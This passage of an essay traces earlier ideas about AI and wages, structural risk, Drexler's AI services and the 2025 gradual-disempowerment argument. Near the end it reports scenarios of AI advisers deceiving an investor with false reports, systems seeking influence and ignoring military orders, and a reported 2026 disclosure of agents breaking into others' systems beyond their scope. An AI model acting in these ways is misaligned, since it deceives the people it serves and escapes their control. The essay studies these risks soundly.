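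If an explosion were near, productivity growth should have been speeding up and capital's share rising towards 100 per cent. Productivity growth was slowing instead, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Hanson's post, the best estimates contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions. Nordhaus concluded that the explosion was not near, which the forum post interprets as not before 2100.

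The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way in 2015, but they might give little warning of a later one. In Hanson's model, and in Korinek and Stiglitz's, growth and wages can look ordinary until machine workers become cheaper than people.

### Wages and jobs since 2025

Theorists have not settled whether wages would survive full automation. Even in Restrepo's more hopeful 2025 model, average wages are higher only if output rises in proportion to computing power, and it might stop doing so if computers ran short of land or energy.

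The evidence on jobs is also mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to show that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Humlum and Vestergaard studied eleven exposed occupations in Denmark and found, also in 2025, that chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

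Both results could be correct. If a firm stops hiring graduates but keeps paying its existing staff the same, a study of existing workers could miss the change. But American technology firms also cut back after 2022 for other reasons, including higher interest rates and too much hiring during the pandemic, and these are hard to separate from the effect of AI.

The American pattern resembles Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, in which machines replace beginners and help the experienced. They had offered some earlier evidence that American men aged 45 to 54 had a median income 4 per cent higher than men aged 25 to 34 in 1950, and 41 per cent higher in 2011. Among women, the gap shrank slightly after 1970. Economists also disagree about whether machines caused the changes of those decades. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, a later version of the argument that machines can make later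 generations poorer, cites Mishel and colleagues, who thought the timing of changes in American pay and employment did not fit that explanation.

Stiglitz and Cowen have both since signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring great wealth and large-scale job displacement. Cowen still does not expect mass unemployment, because he thinks people who lose their jobs will find others. Korinek and Stiglitz agreed that this usually happens, but thought it might stop once machines could do the new jobs too.

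## Structural risk in the first AI governance agendas, 2018 and 2019

In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, by then at the University of Oxford, published *AI Governance*, a research agenda for a field that hardly existed (Dafoe 2018). It covered the economists' worries about wages alongside nuclear war, dictatorship and machines that pursue the wrong goals. Dafoe distinguished AI safety, which studies how to build AI, from AI governance, which studies the institutions in which people build and use it. He concentrated on extreme risks, but noted that this did not mean he thought them likely.

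He listed four sources of catastrophe:

1. Lasting totalitarian rule, supported by lie detectors, mass persuasion, autonomous weapons and constant surveillance.
2. War between great powers, which one side might start to prevent the other from getting ahead, or which might escalate faster than people could manage.
3. Superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values, which is more likely if developers are racing.
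4. "Systematic value erosion from competition", in which each actor repeatedly faces a steep trade-off between what it ultimately values and what it must do to keep its power and wealth.

Only the third requires a failure of control. Dafoe introduced the fourth as something that could happen even if people escaped the other three.

Value erosion is the kind of trap that Alexander had called Moloch. It doesn't require anyone to be replaced, as the selection argument does. Suppose a newspaper owner cares about accuracy, but her rivals use software that writes and publishes articles in seconds, with more mistakes. She can keep up only by dismissing her fact-checkers. In the selection argument, she refuses, goes bankrupt and loses her readers to a less careful owner. Value erosion happens if she instead dismisses the fact-checkers and keeps the newspaper, giving up accuracy although she values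 it as much as ever and the software does what its users want.

Dafoe described value erosion in a single sentence, and none of the agenda's section headings mentions it. But he discussed a closely related trade-off, between safety and performance, at more length. He thought it would be manageable if safety cost little performance and small differences in performance did not matter much. An invented example shows how important the second condition is. Two firms share a market, and safety features make one firm's product 5 per cent worse. Its share of the market is

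0.95^k / (0.95^k + 1)

where k measures how strongly customers react to differences in performance. If k is 1, the safer firm keeps 48.7 per cent of the market. If k is 20, it keeps only 26 per cent. The safety features cost the same in both cases, but in the second the firm has a strong reason to remove them.

### Jobs, taxes and soldiers

Dafoe thought AI was very likely to increase inequality. Copying a digital product costs almost nothing, so one firm can supply a whole market. People who lost middle-class jobs tended to find worse-paid ones. Capital is also spread much less equally than the ability to work, so inequality rises as more income goes to capital.

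Dafoe worried that if governments taxed the winners, AI companies would move to wherever taxes were lowest, and countries would compete to attract them. He asked whether governments could agree on a global tax, or whether the companies' assets were too tied to one place to move. The land tax that Korinek and Stiglitz relied on is safer in this respect because land cannot move. A software company can move more easily, though its data centres perhaps cannot.

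On dictatorship, he shared the concern in Bostrom's book that a ruler with loyal machines would no longer need the cooperation of human soldiers, who sometimes refuse. In December 1989, for example, the Romanian army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government fell almost at once.

AI might also help citizens. Dafoe imagined an American who could promise to vote for a third-party candidate if 40 per cent of other voters did the same. Personal AI advisers might help people take part in politics more easily, but he suspected that they would require AI close to human level and so arrive relatively late. Surveillance can be done with much less advanced AI. *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reported his view that more data, sensors and computing power could produce mass unemployment and a few dominant firms even without further advances in AI technology.

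### Policy aims that remain when AI is safe

Dafoe also worked with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn on *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a paper about what governments should aim for if superintelligence were coming. They first drafted it in 2016 and published it as a book chapter in 2020. They asked in which direction the prospect of superintelligence should move a person's political views, wherever that person started, and tried not to choose between those views.

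They group their aims under efficiency, allocation, population and process. AI safety, meaning techniques that make a superintelligent system behave as intended, is one of four aims under efficiency. The three aims under allocation would matter even if those techniques worked perfectly.

The first is that everyone should benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a disaster, so fairness requires that she also share the gains.

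The second is "epsilon-magnanimity", named after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. A very rich state might give everybody an excellent life for 0.1 per cent of its output. Bostrom and colleagues therefore thought that whether the powerful gave anything mattered more than whether they were very generous.

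Competition could wear down even this small amount of generosity, but slowly. Suppose two states of equal size each invest a fifth of their output, and growth is proportional to investment. If one gives away 0.1 per cent of its output and takes all of it from investment, its investment and growth both fall by 0.5 per cent, so it grows at 2.985 per cent a year instead of 3. It falls to half its rival's size only after the rival's economy has doubled 200 times, which takes about 4,600 years at 3 per cent growth. In Hanson's emulation economy, which doubles every month, it would take about 17 years. A state could therefore make small gifts for a long time without falling far behind, unless growth became extremely fast, and Bostrom and colleagues were writing about a period when growth might become that fast.

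The third aim is continuity, which means keeping order and preventing wealth and power from concentrating or changing hands more than necessary. Bostrom and colleagues expanded on the worry about dictatorship, adding that a regime with automated security could take a larger share of the country's output.

Bostrom and colleagues thought it would help to agree early on sharing, while nobody knew who would build superintelligence. Most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten. Such a political agreement would resemble the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz said no company sells.

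The two aims under "population" concern digital minds. The first is to prevent their mistreatment, which could happen unnoticed inside a computer and on an enormous scale. A country that protected digital workers might lose business to one that did not. The second is to coordinate the creation of new minds so as to avoid a Malthusian condition and the vote buying that had worried Grace's readers. The paper suggests, as one of those readers had, that a mind could share its vote with its copies.

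Preventing mistreatment is partly a matter of control, because Bostrom and colleagues wanted an ideal method of control to cover what happens inside a machine as well as what it does. The aims about distribution have no such technical component. They conflict with the process aim that governments should be able to change constitutions and impose global rules quickly, because those powers would be very useful to anyone trying to take over.

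### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the agenda, Dafoe wrote of "AI systemic risks", which emerge from many agents competing and cooperating, as opposed to accidents with one system. Six months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe replaced "systemic" with "structural" and added this category to the two that most analysts were using, accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse happens when someone uses a system unethically, most clearly when they mean harm. Analysts who take a structural perspective examine how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the technology.

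For example, a country that can hide some of its nuclear-armed missiles and submarines can strike back after an attack, so it does not have to fire first in a crisis. If AI helped a rival find them by analysing huge amounts of sensor data, the country might fear losing them and fire first. This could happen even if AI took no part in the fighting and the software that found the submarines worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. They also saw structural mechanisms in forecasts that AI would replace workers, favour big companies and erode privacy.

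Competition can also lead people to build or use AI dangerously. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause serious accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. If those adversaries reason the same way, each side may build the weapons because it suspects the other is building them.

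### One crash under three headings

In March 2018 an experimental Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road at night. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off.

Viewed as an accident, the crash was a car's failure to stop for someone in its path, and the remedy would be better software and more careful engineers. American crash investigators later found that the designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing, so the technical problem was larger than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account suggests.

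The case fits misuse less well, because nobody wanted to hurt anyone. But the engineers disabled the brake on purpose, and the employee who was supposed to take over in an emergency was looking at her phone. Seen as misuse, the remedy would be rules and punishments for people who act this way.

A structural account starts with why the engineers disabled the brake. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. If one of them had resigned in protest, a replacement would have faced the same pressure.

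Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking who set off the avalanche. Suppose 100 skiers cross a slope and each has a 1 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance that at least one does is 63.4 per cent. Eliminating one skier's chance of starting an avalanche lowers the total only to 63.0 per cent, while moving the route to gentler ground that halves every skier's chance lowers it to 39 per cent.

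The comparison is exaggerated if it is taken to mean that individuals hardly matter. Uber's rivals faced the same competition, and none of their test cars had killed a pedestrian. Competition made a bad decision at Uber more likely, but not inevitable.

Within a country, regulators and courts can change the incentives for every company at once. No authority can do this for all states, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe looked to treaties. Their examples were the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002. The Montreal Protocol has lasted, partly because manufacturers found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, so countries gave up little by complying. Agreements on AI will probably be harder to keep where safety requires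 a country to give up a large military or economic advantage.

### Drexler's bounded services

A month before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical argument that advanced AI did not have to be a single machine with its own goals. He proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a task, such as translating a document or designing a bridge, and one of them develops new services.

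Drexler gave the steps in slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019). Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can increasingly automate them, including the research that improves AI. Technology then improves faster and faster, until services exist for every task people can do and more. Together these services are as general as a superintelligent agent, but no single system has to plan its own improvement or pursue a goal of its own. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that agents are useful products in this picture but not central to it.

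Dafoe's agenda had listed building services instead of general agents as one way to make AI safe. This would not by itself reduce value erosion. A supermarket chain might buy one service to set prices, another to plan staffing and a third to lobby the government. Each service would do its task and stop, with no goals of its own. But if the managers chose the most profitable plan each time, within a few years the chain could have few employees and have helped to defeat a tax that would have supported the people who lost their jobs. Better engineering of the services would not prevent this, because they would already be doing what the managers asked.

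Drexler recognized that AI services could cause harm, and his report includes sections on bad actors, disruptive uses and addictive products. But he argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. This is plausible for slow decisions, since a board that meets once a month loses little by taking a day to consider the options its AI services suggest. It is less plausible for the weapons that worried Work, where a day's delay could mean defeat. Even a board that keeps the final decision may have only one option that lets the company survive.

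*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose writer had discussed the model with Drexler several times, called it important but was sceptical about many of its conclusions. Companies have since sold AI mostly as services, but one general model often provides many of them, and companies also sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drexler's argument is therefore more convincing as a case that advanced AI could consist of bounded services than as a prediction that it will.

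### Whether structural risk is a separate kind

In the Uber case, structure was a cause of an event that also counts as an accident, while the nuclear case may involve no accident or misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, and warns that on this view it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the danger from AI is structural.

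The crash shows why the shares of harm assigned to different causes need not add up to 100 per cent. The woman might have lived if the engineers had left the brake on, or if they had felt no pressure to turn it off. If either change would have been enough to save her, the whole death could be attributed to each factor, for a total of 200 per cent.

One can still ask, as the post recommends, how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures. For self-driving cars, researchers could compare crash rates before and after a new liability law. They can't do this for a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship, so estimates of how much structure matters there will depend heavily on judgement.

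Comments under the post also dispute the word "accident", since Uber's engineers must have known that their decision would make the car less safe. One comment lists the grades of fault that lawyers use: intending harm, knowing that it will follow, knowing that it might, failing to realise that it might, and being unable to foresee it. Most of these fall between malice and pure accident. They describe an engineer's fault more precisely than three headings can, but they apply to individuals, so they would not help describe a loss of jobs or privacy that results from thousands of lawful decisions. A separate heading is most useful for such losses.

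### What later writers did with the term

Dafoe (2022) kept value erosion as one of four groups of risk, but widened the group that had been about totalitarianism to include inequality and turbulence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* cites the 2018 agenda but instead studies "cooperation failures", such as destructive conflict and coercion, among actors that use advanced AI. It defines these as inefficiencies, meaning that another outcome could have been better for everyone involved. This definition covers an arms race well but automation less well, because owners may gain everything that workers lose, in which case no agreement would suit both.

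Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reviewed many later schemes for classifying AI risks. One that Google DeepMind researchers used in 2025 divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Another, from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about thirty governments, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report's second edition, in February 2026, put effects on jobs and on human autonomy under systemic risks. The official Chinese scheme that Chin described separates risks inherent in models, data and systems from risks in their use, and has no structural category.

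Chin himself used "structural" for harm that arises through feedback loops and chains of small failures, as when a minor disruption brings down a tightly planned supply chain. The railway timetables of 1914 fit both this meaning and the original one, but the Uber crash fits only the original, because the company's incentives led to the woman's death by a short and direct path.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI departs furthest from Dafoe's usage. According to Chin, its four "systemic risks" are cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In European law, "systemic" refers to how much harm the most capable models could do, whereas Dafoe used it for harm that arises from the way many actors interact. None of the four risks would cover a product that did what its buyers wanted and put half of a country's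 office workers out of a job.

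## How much of the 2025 argument on gradual disempowerment was already stated

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if developers learned to make each AI system do what they intended. Earlier writers had already stated most of the steps in this argument, usually one or two each.

### The six claims and their credits

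Kulveit and colleagues built the argument from six claims:

1. Large social systems such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
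4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them fail together, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

One of their examples is coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas who have never met a customer supply her with coffee because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because she has a job. If machines did her job and she had no other income, those suppliers would have no reason to serve her.

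Kulveit and colleagues credit Bostrom's 2002 survey with the idea that evolution could slowly erode human values, and his 2014 book with the Disneyland scenario. They also cite Alexander's 2016 essay on self-sufficient automated companies, Dafoe's 2015 article on competition between states, Hanson's *The Age of Em*, and Korinek and Stiglitz on machines that outbid people for necessities. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly on how states depend on their citizens. Tilly argued in 1990 that rulers became more responsive as they came to need people's taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues describe their own work as generalising earlier studies that looked at societal systems in isolation.

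The 2025 paper's reference list does not include Butler, Wiener, Leontief or Moravec. It has nothing by Hanson from before 2016, and it leaves out Bostrom's 2004 essay on evolution and Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Harari appears only as one of many co-authors of a 2023 paper on managing AI risks. Kulveit and colleagues may still have known the older work. For example, they thanked Shulman for helpful conversations but listed none of his writing. Some of the missing texts, however, are closer to the six claims than the ones they cited.

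| Claim | An early version | The closest version before 2019 | What the closest version lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems serve people, but need not | Ricardo, 1821 | Alexander, 2014 | Culture as a separate system |
| 2. They do so partly because they need people | Butler, 1863, about machines | Tilly, 1990 | Anything beyond the state |
| 3. Less need for people means drift | Kaczynski, 1995 | Harari, 2016 | Culture's need for people |
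| 4. AI pursues harmful rewards more effectively | Wiener, 1950 | Alexander, 2014 | AI that searches for the rewards itself |
| 5. Failures spread between systems | Brain, 2003, in fiction | Bostrom, 2004 | Culture, and remedies that backfire |
| 6. People end up without influence, or worse | Butler, 1863 | Bostrom, 2004 | A focus on humans rather than conscious minds |

Somebody may well find earlier versions of each.

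### Institutions that need people

Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would need people to maintain them. This is the second claim, applied to engines instead of governments and markets. He did not make the third claim.

Alexander's example of an Ethiopian coffee plantation, which has to satisfy its pickers only until robots can replace them, covers the first claim and much of the third, at least for the economy. *Notes on Moloch*, a reader's summary of his 2014 essay, states the first claim more bluntly. It attributes existing systems to incentives rather than to anyone's design, and gives the example of Las Vegas, which exists because of a known bias in how people respond to rewards.

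Harari came even closer to the 2025 argument. *Homo Deus*, as summarised in The Philippine Star's *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019), warns about people who are no longer useful as workers or soldiers. That warning puts the second and third claims into one sentence, more than eight years before Kulveit and colleagues. Afflictor's *None Of This Puts Us In The Realm Of The Gods* quotes an article on Harari noting that 93 million Americans have no job and are still valued. Harari answered that he meant "useless" to the economic and political system, not in a moral sense.

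The idea that institutions serve people partly because they need them therefore predates 2025, and writers had applied it to states before 2016. Kulveit and colleagues gave it more weight than most earlier writers did. They suggested that a state's need for its citizens may protect them more than elections do, and that people overlook this because they have never seen such dependence disappear. The second claim is a little overstated, because their own example of oil states shows part of the dependence disappearing. The difference between Qatar and Norway also suggests that elections can matter a great deal when this happens.

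Wiener's warning about obedient machines in badly directed companies and Dafoe's "value erosion" both preceded the fourth claim. Kulveit and colleagues added that AI could systematically look for harmful opportunities. Companies already test versions of a web page against each other to see which keeps people looking longest. An AI system could try far more versions, including some that manipulate people in ways no designer would have thought of, without disobeying anyone.

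### Culture without people

The most original part of the paper is its argument about culture, which Kulveit and colleagues defined to include beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They treated these as spreading from person to person and competing for followers. A harmful practice can spread, but if it damages its followers badly enough, their community shrinks or loses out to others. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now. This limit holds only while beliefs need human followers. If AI systems could write, repeat and act on a doctrine among themselves, it could flourish however much it harmed people.

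*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of August 2025 notes on the paper, calls this a great point. It says that culture in the past had to take forms that kept people productive and therefore alive.

The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so developers trained later models on text that described Sydney. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues accepted that the harm so far was small. The example also still depends on people finding Sydney interesting enough to write about.

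Hanson and Bostrom had already considered cultural evolution, but they were interested in how culture changes minds rather than in whether it would continue to depend on human minds. Hanson thought in 1994 that emulations would pass on their values to copies so reliably that ideas would have less room to spread independently than they do among humans. Bostrom mentioned that new ideas might turn a contented mind into a growth-maximiser.

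Harari came close to naming all three systems when he described, in an article published by TED, a class of people without any "economic, political or even artistic value". But he was listing contributions that people might no longer be able to make. Kulveit and colleagues thought people could lose a different kind of influence over culture. Even someone who has never painted or written anything helps decide which jokes, manners and beliefs survive, by repeating some and ignoring others.

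### Remedies that move the problem elsewhere

Harari also made part of the fifth claim. When someone at a talk in 2016 suggested that people without work could play football and read poetry, Harari answered that "once you lose economic power you lose political power", according to Smith (2016) in *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*. In *Reboot for the AI revolution*, reprinted by the Living Library, Harari argued that socialists in the twentieth century taught workers to turn their economic importance into political influence, but that people with no economic importance might have to struggle against irrelevance instead of exploitation.

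Bostrom had already described a loop between money and law, in which rich growth-maximisers win laws that make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues added culture as a third system, with each of the three able to affect the other two. Four of the six possible influences therefore involve culture. Earlier writers had touched on some of these but had not worked through them all. Dafoe, for example, listed mass persuasion among the supports of a dictatorship.

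The most useful addition in the 2025 argument is that a remedy in one system can put more strain on another. Suppose AI replaces most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen $40,000 a year. This solves the immediate problem of income, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. An official could try to silence a critic by threatening to stop her payments. Leontief, Moravec, and Korinek and Stiglitz all proposed transfers of this kind, and mostly treated the state as the source of the solution. Wiener's plan for a union to own a share of the machines would leave people less exposed to such threats, though they would still need courts to enforce their ownership.

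*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post, argues that specialists often miss this. An economist may answer that states can regulate markets, and someone else may answer that culture can influence states. Each answer is reasonable if the system it relies on still depends on people, but AI may be reducing that dependence in all of these systems at once.

Pensions today suggest that depending on the state for income does not by itself make people politically weak. Many old people get most of their income from the state, yet politicians are usually afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote in large numbers. Dependence on a payment can even make people more politically active. It becomes dangerous when their votes stop mattering, so the argument for disempowerment needs a separate reason to expect that votes will stop mattering. Kulveit and colleagues offered several,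 including automated police that could stop protests before they began and laws too complex for voters to follow.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. The second point is somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues did discuss protest and gave reasons why it might fail. But older writers gave resistance a larger role. Wiener tried to organise it, Vonnegut wrote a novel about it, and Korinek and Stiglitz thought it could be rational. Jedlička also calls gradual scenarios a new class. They do differ from the sudden takeovers he contrasts them with, but Bostrom had already separated sudden disasters ("bangs") from gradual ones ("whimpers") in 2002.

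Most of the paper's remedies are familiar too. They include taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight, and AI delegates to represent people's interests, much like the trustees in Bostrom's 2014 book. Kulveit and colleagues expected limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that held back might fall behind others. The same difficulty had led Bostrom to the singleton. Kulveit and colleagues instead called for international coordination and for research into keeping whole societies aligned with people's interests, and admitted that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan.

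### The same future, judged differently

The paper's "relative disempowerment" is almost exactly the "rich but marginalized lineage" that Hanson expected in 1994. It also matches the slower of the two defeats Bostrom imagined for eudaemonic agents, in which they survive but their share of wealth shrinks.

A retiree whose investments pay $40,000 a year might receive $400,000 some decades later, but if total income has grown a thousandfold, her share is a hundredth of what it was. Hanson thought people like her would have gained. Bostrom would have called the outcome a disaster if growth-maximisers had spent the rest of the wealth on nothing worthwhile. Kulveit and colleagues also considered it an enormous loss, because people like her could no longer direct the economy towards ends they had chosen. They compared such people's position in culture to that of many Indigenous peoples in North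 America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence within modern states.

Much of this disagreement comes from three premises.

One question is whether property will stay secure, as Hanson expected. Kulveit and colleagues took seriously the possibility, which they found in Korinek and Stiglitz, that people would be too weak to defend their property. Someone who accepts Hanson's premise can regard people's falling share of the economy as harmless, but if the premise is wrong, that decline also makes them less able to resist theft.

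The second is whether owners can keep their share of capital. Kulveit and colleagues cited a 2025 essay by Beren Millidge, who pointed out that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In an invented example, landowners and industrialists each start with half of a country's wealth. The landowners' wealth grows by 1 per cent a year and the industrialists' by 3 per cent. After a century the landowners are 2.7 times as rich, but hold only 12 per cent of the total. An index fund would have protected them better than land, if they reinvested most of the returns and the fund could buy shares in the new firms. Many of the real aristocrats stayed very rich, so their history is good evidence for relative disempowerment but weak evidence for absolute disempowerment.

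The third premise is about who counts as "us". Hanson regarded emulations as people's descendants, so a world run by emulations would still be in human hands in the sense that mattered to him. Bostrom cared about conscious minds, whatever they were made of. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about humanity and about AI systems that are not copies of anyone. Hanson could accept all six of their claims about such systems and still defend his own forecast.

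*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people's loss of meaningful influence as an existential catastrophe only if they permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. It places the idea of prosperous but powerless people in a tradition that goes back to Bostrom's 2002 survey. Under Bostrom's selection argument, the loss would be permanent because those who fall behind in growth keep falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues relied more on police being automated, institutions becoming incomprehensible and people's labour never being needed again.

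### Christiano's bridge from the older work

Christiano himself reached opposite conclusions at different times. In a 2013 essay he expected a mostly good future, because agents that planned well could build successors that shared their values exactly. In *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, he assumed that people could not build such successors. A reader who reviewed the post in its comments called its first part a dark mirror of the 2013 essay.

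The post and the 2025 paper both describe a decline in which nobody can point to the moment when things went wrong, and in which a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano said that none of his concerns was new. The two accounts differ in what they assume about the machines. An investor might want her money to clean up a river. In Christiano's account, her machine advisers have learned to make her feel that she has had an effect, so they send her convincing reports while the river stays dirty. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, she can fail even if her advisers are honest and capable, because her savings are now too small a part of the economy to influence the factories upstream.

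In the second part of the post, people have even less control over the machines. Some systems may seek influence for its own sake and behave well only while doing so is useful to them. Christiano imagined military leaders giving an order one day and finding that the automated forces ignore it.

The 2025 argument rests only partly on obedient machines. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humanity could lose control even if every AI did what it was told. This explains relative disempowerment well, but absolute disempowerment is harder to explain. If AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and every system obeys an owner, then some person or institution wants those resources. A human owner would survive even if other people starved. For everyone to lose, machines must own themselves or serve firms and states that are no longer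 accountable to anyone. Kulveit and colleagues allowed for both possibilities. They also cited Christiano's post when they argued that AI labour might be too fast and complex for people to oversee, so their argument still involves part of the control problem.

### Whether control was a reasonable assumption

Later events cannot show that authors were wrong to stipulate control, because they were not predicting it. The economists who took control for granted were more open to being proved wrong. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during tests. These disclosures show that leading developers cannot yet rely on their systems to stay within limits the way a mill owner could rely on a loom, though they do not show how often agents exceed their scope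 in ordinary use.

The possibility that machines will not stay obedient weakens the older optimistic arguments more than the pessimistic ones. Wiener's argument about wages requires only that machines be cheap and good enough to buy, not that they be perfectly obedient. A firm with 100 clerks might replace 90 of them with unreliable software and keep ten to check its work. Unreliability would slow the loss of jobs without preventing it. Caplan's scenario of rich humans with docile robots, Shulman's of patient space probes, and Korinek and Stiglitz's of taxable landlords all depend on machines that keep doing what people want. Hanson's scenario of human retirees depends on machines that respect the law, even if they don't obey the retirees.

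Kulveit and colleagues claimed only that aligning each system would not be enough, so the disclosures do not refute them. The disclosures do make it more likely that people will face both problems together, and each could make the other worse. For instance, a government that had handed most of its auditing to AI would have few officials left who could tell when an agent had exceeded its authority.
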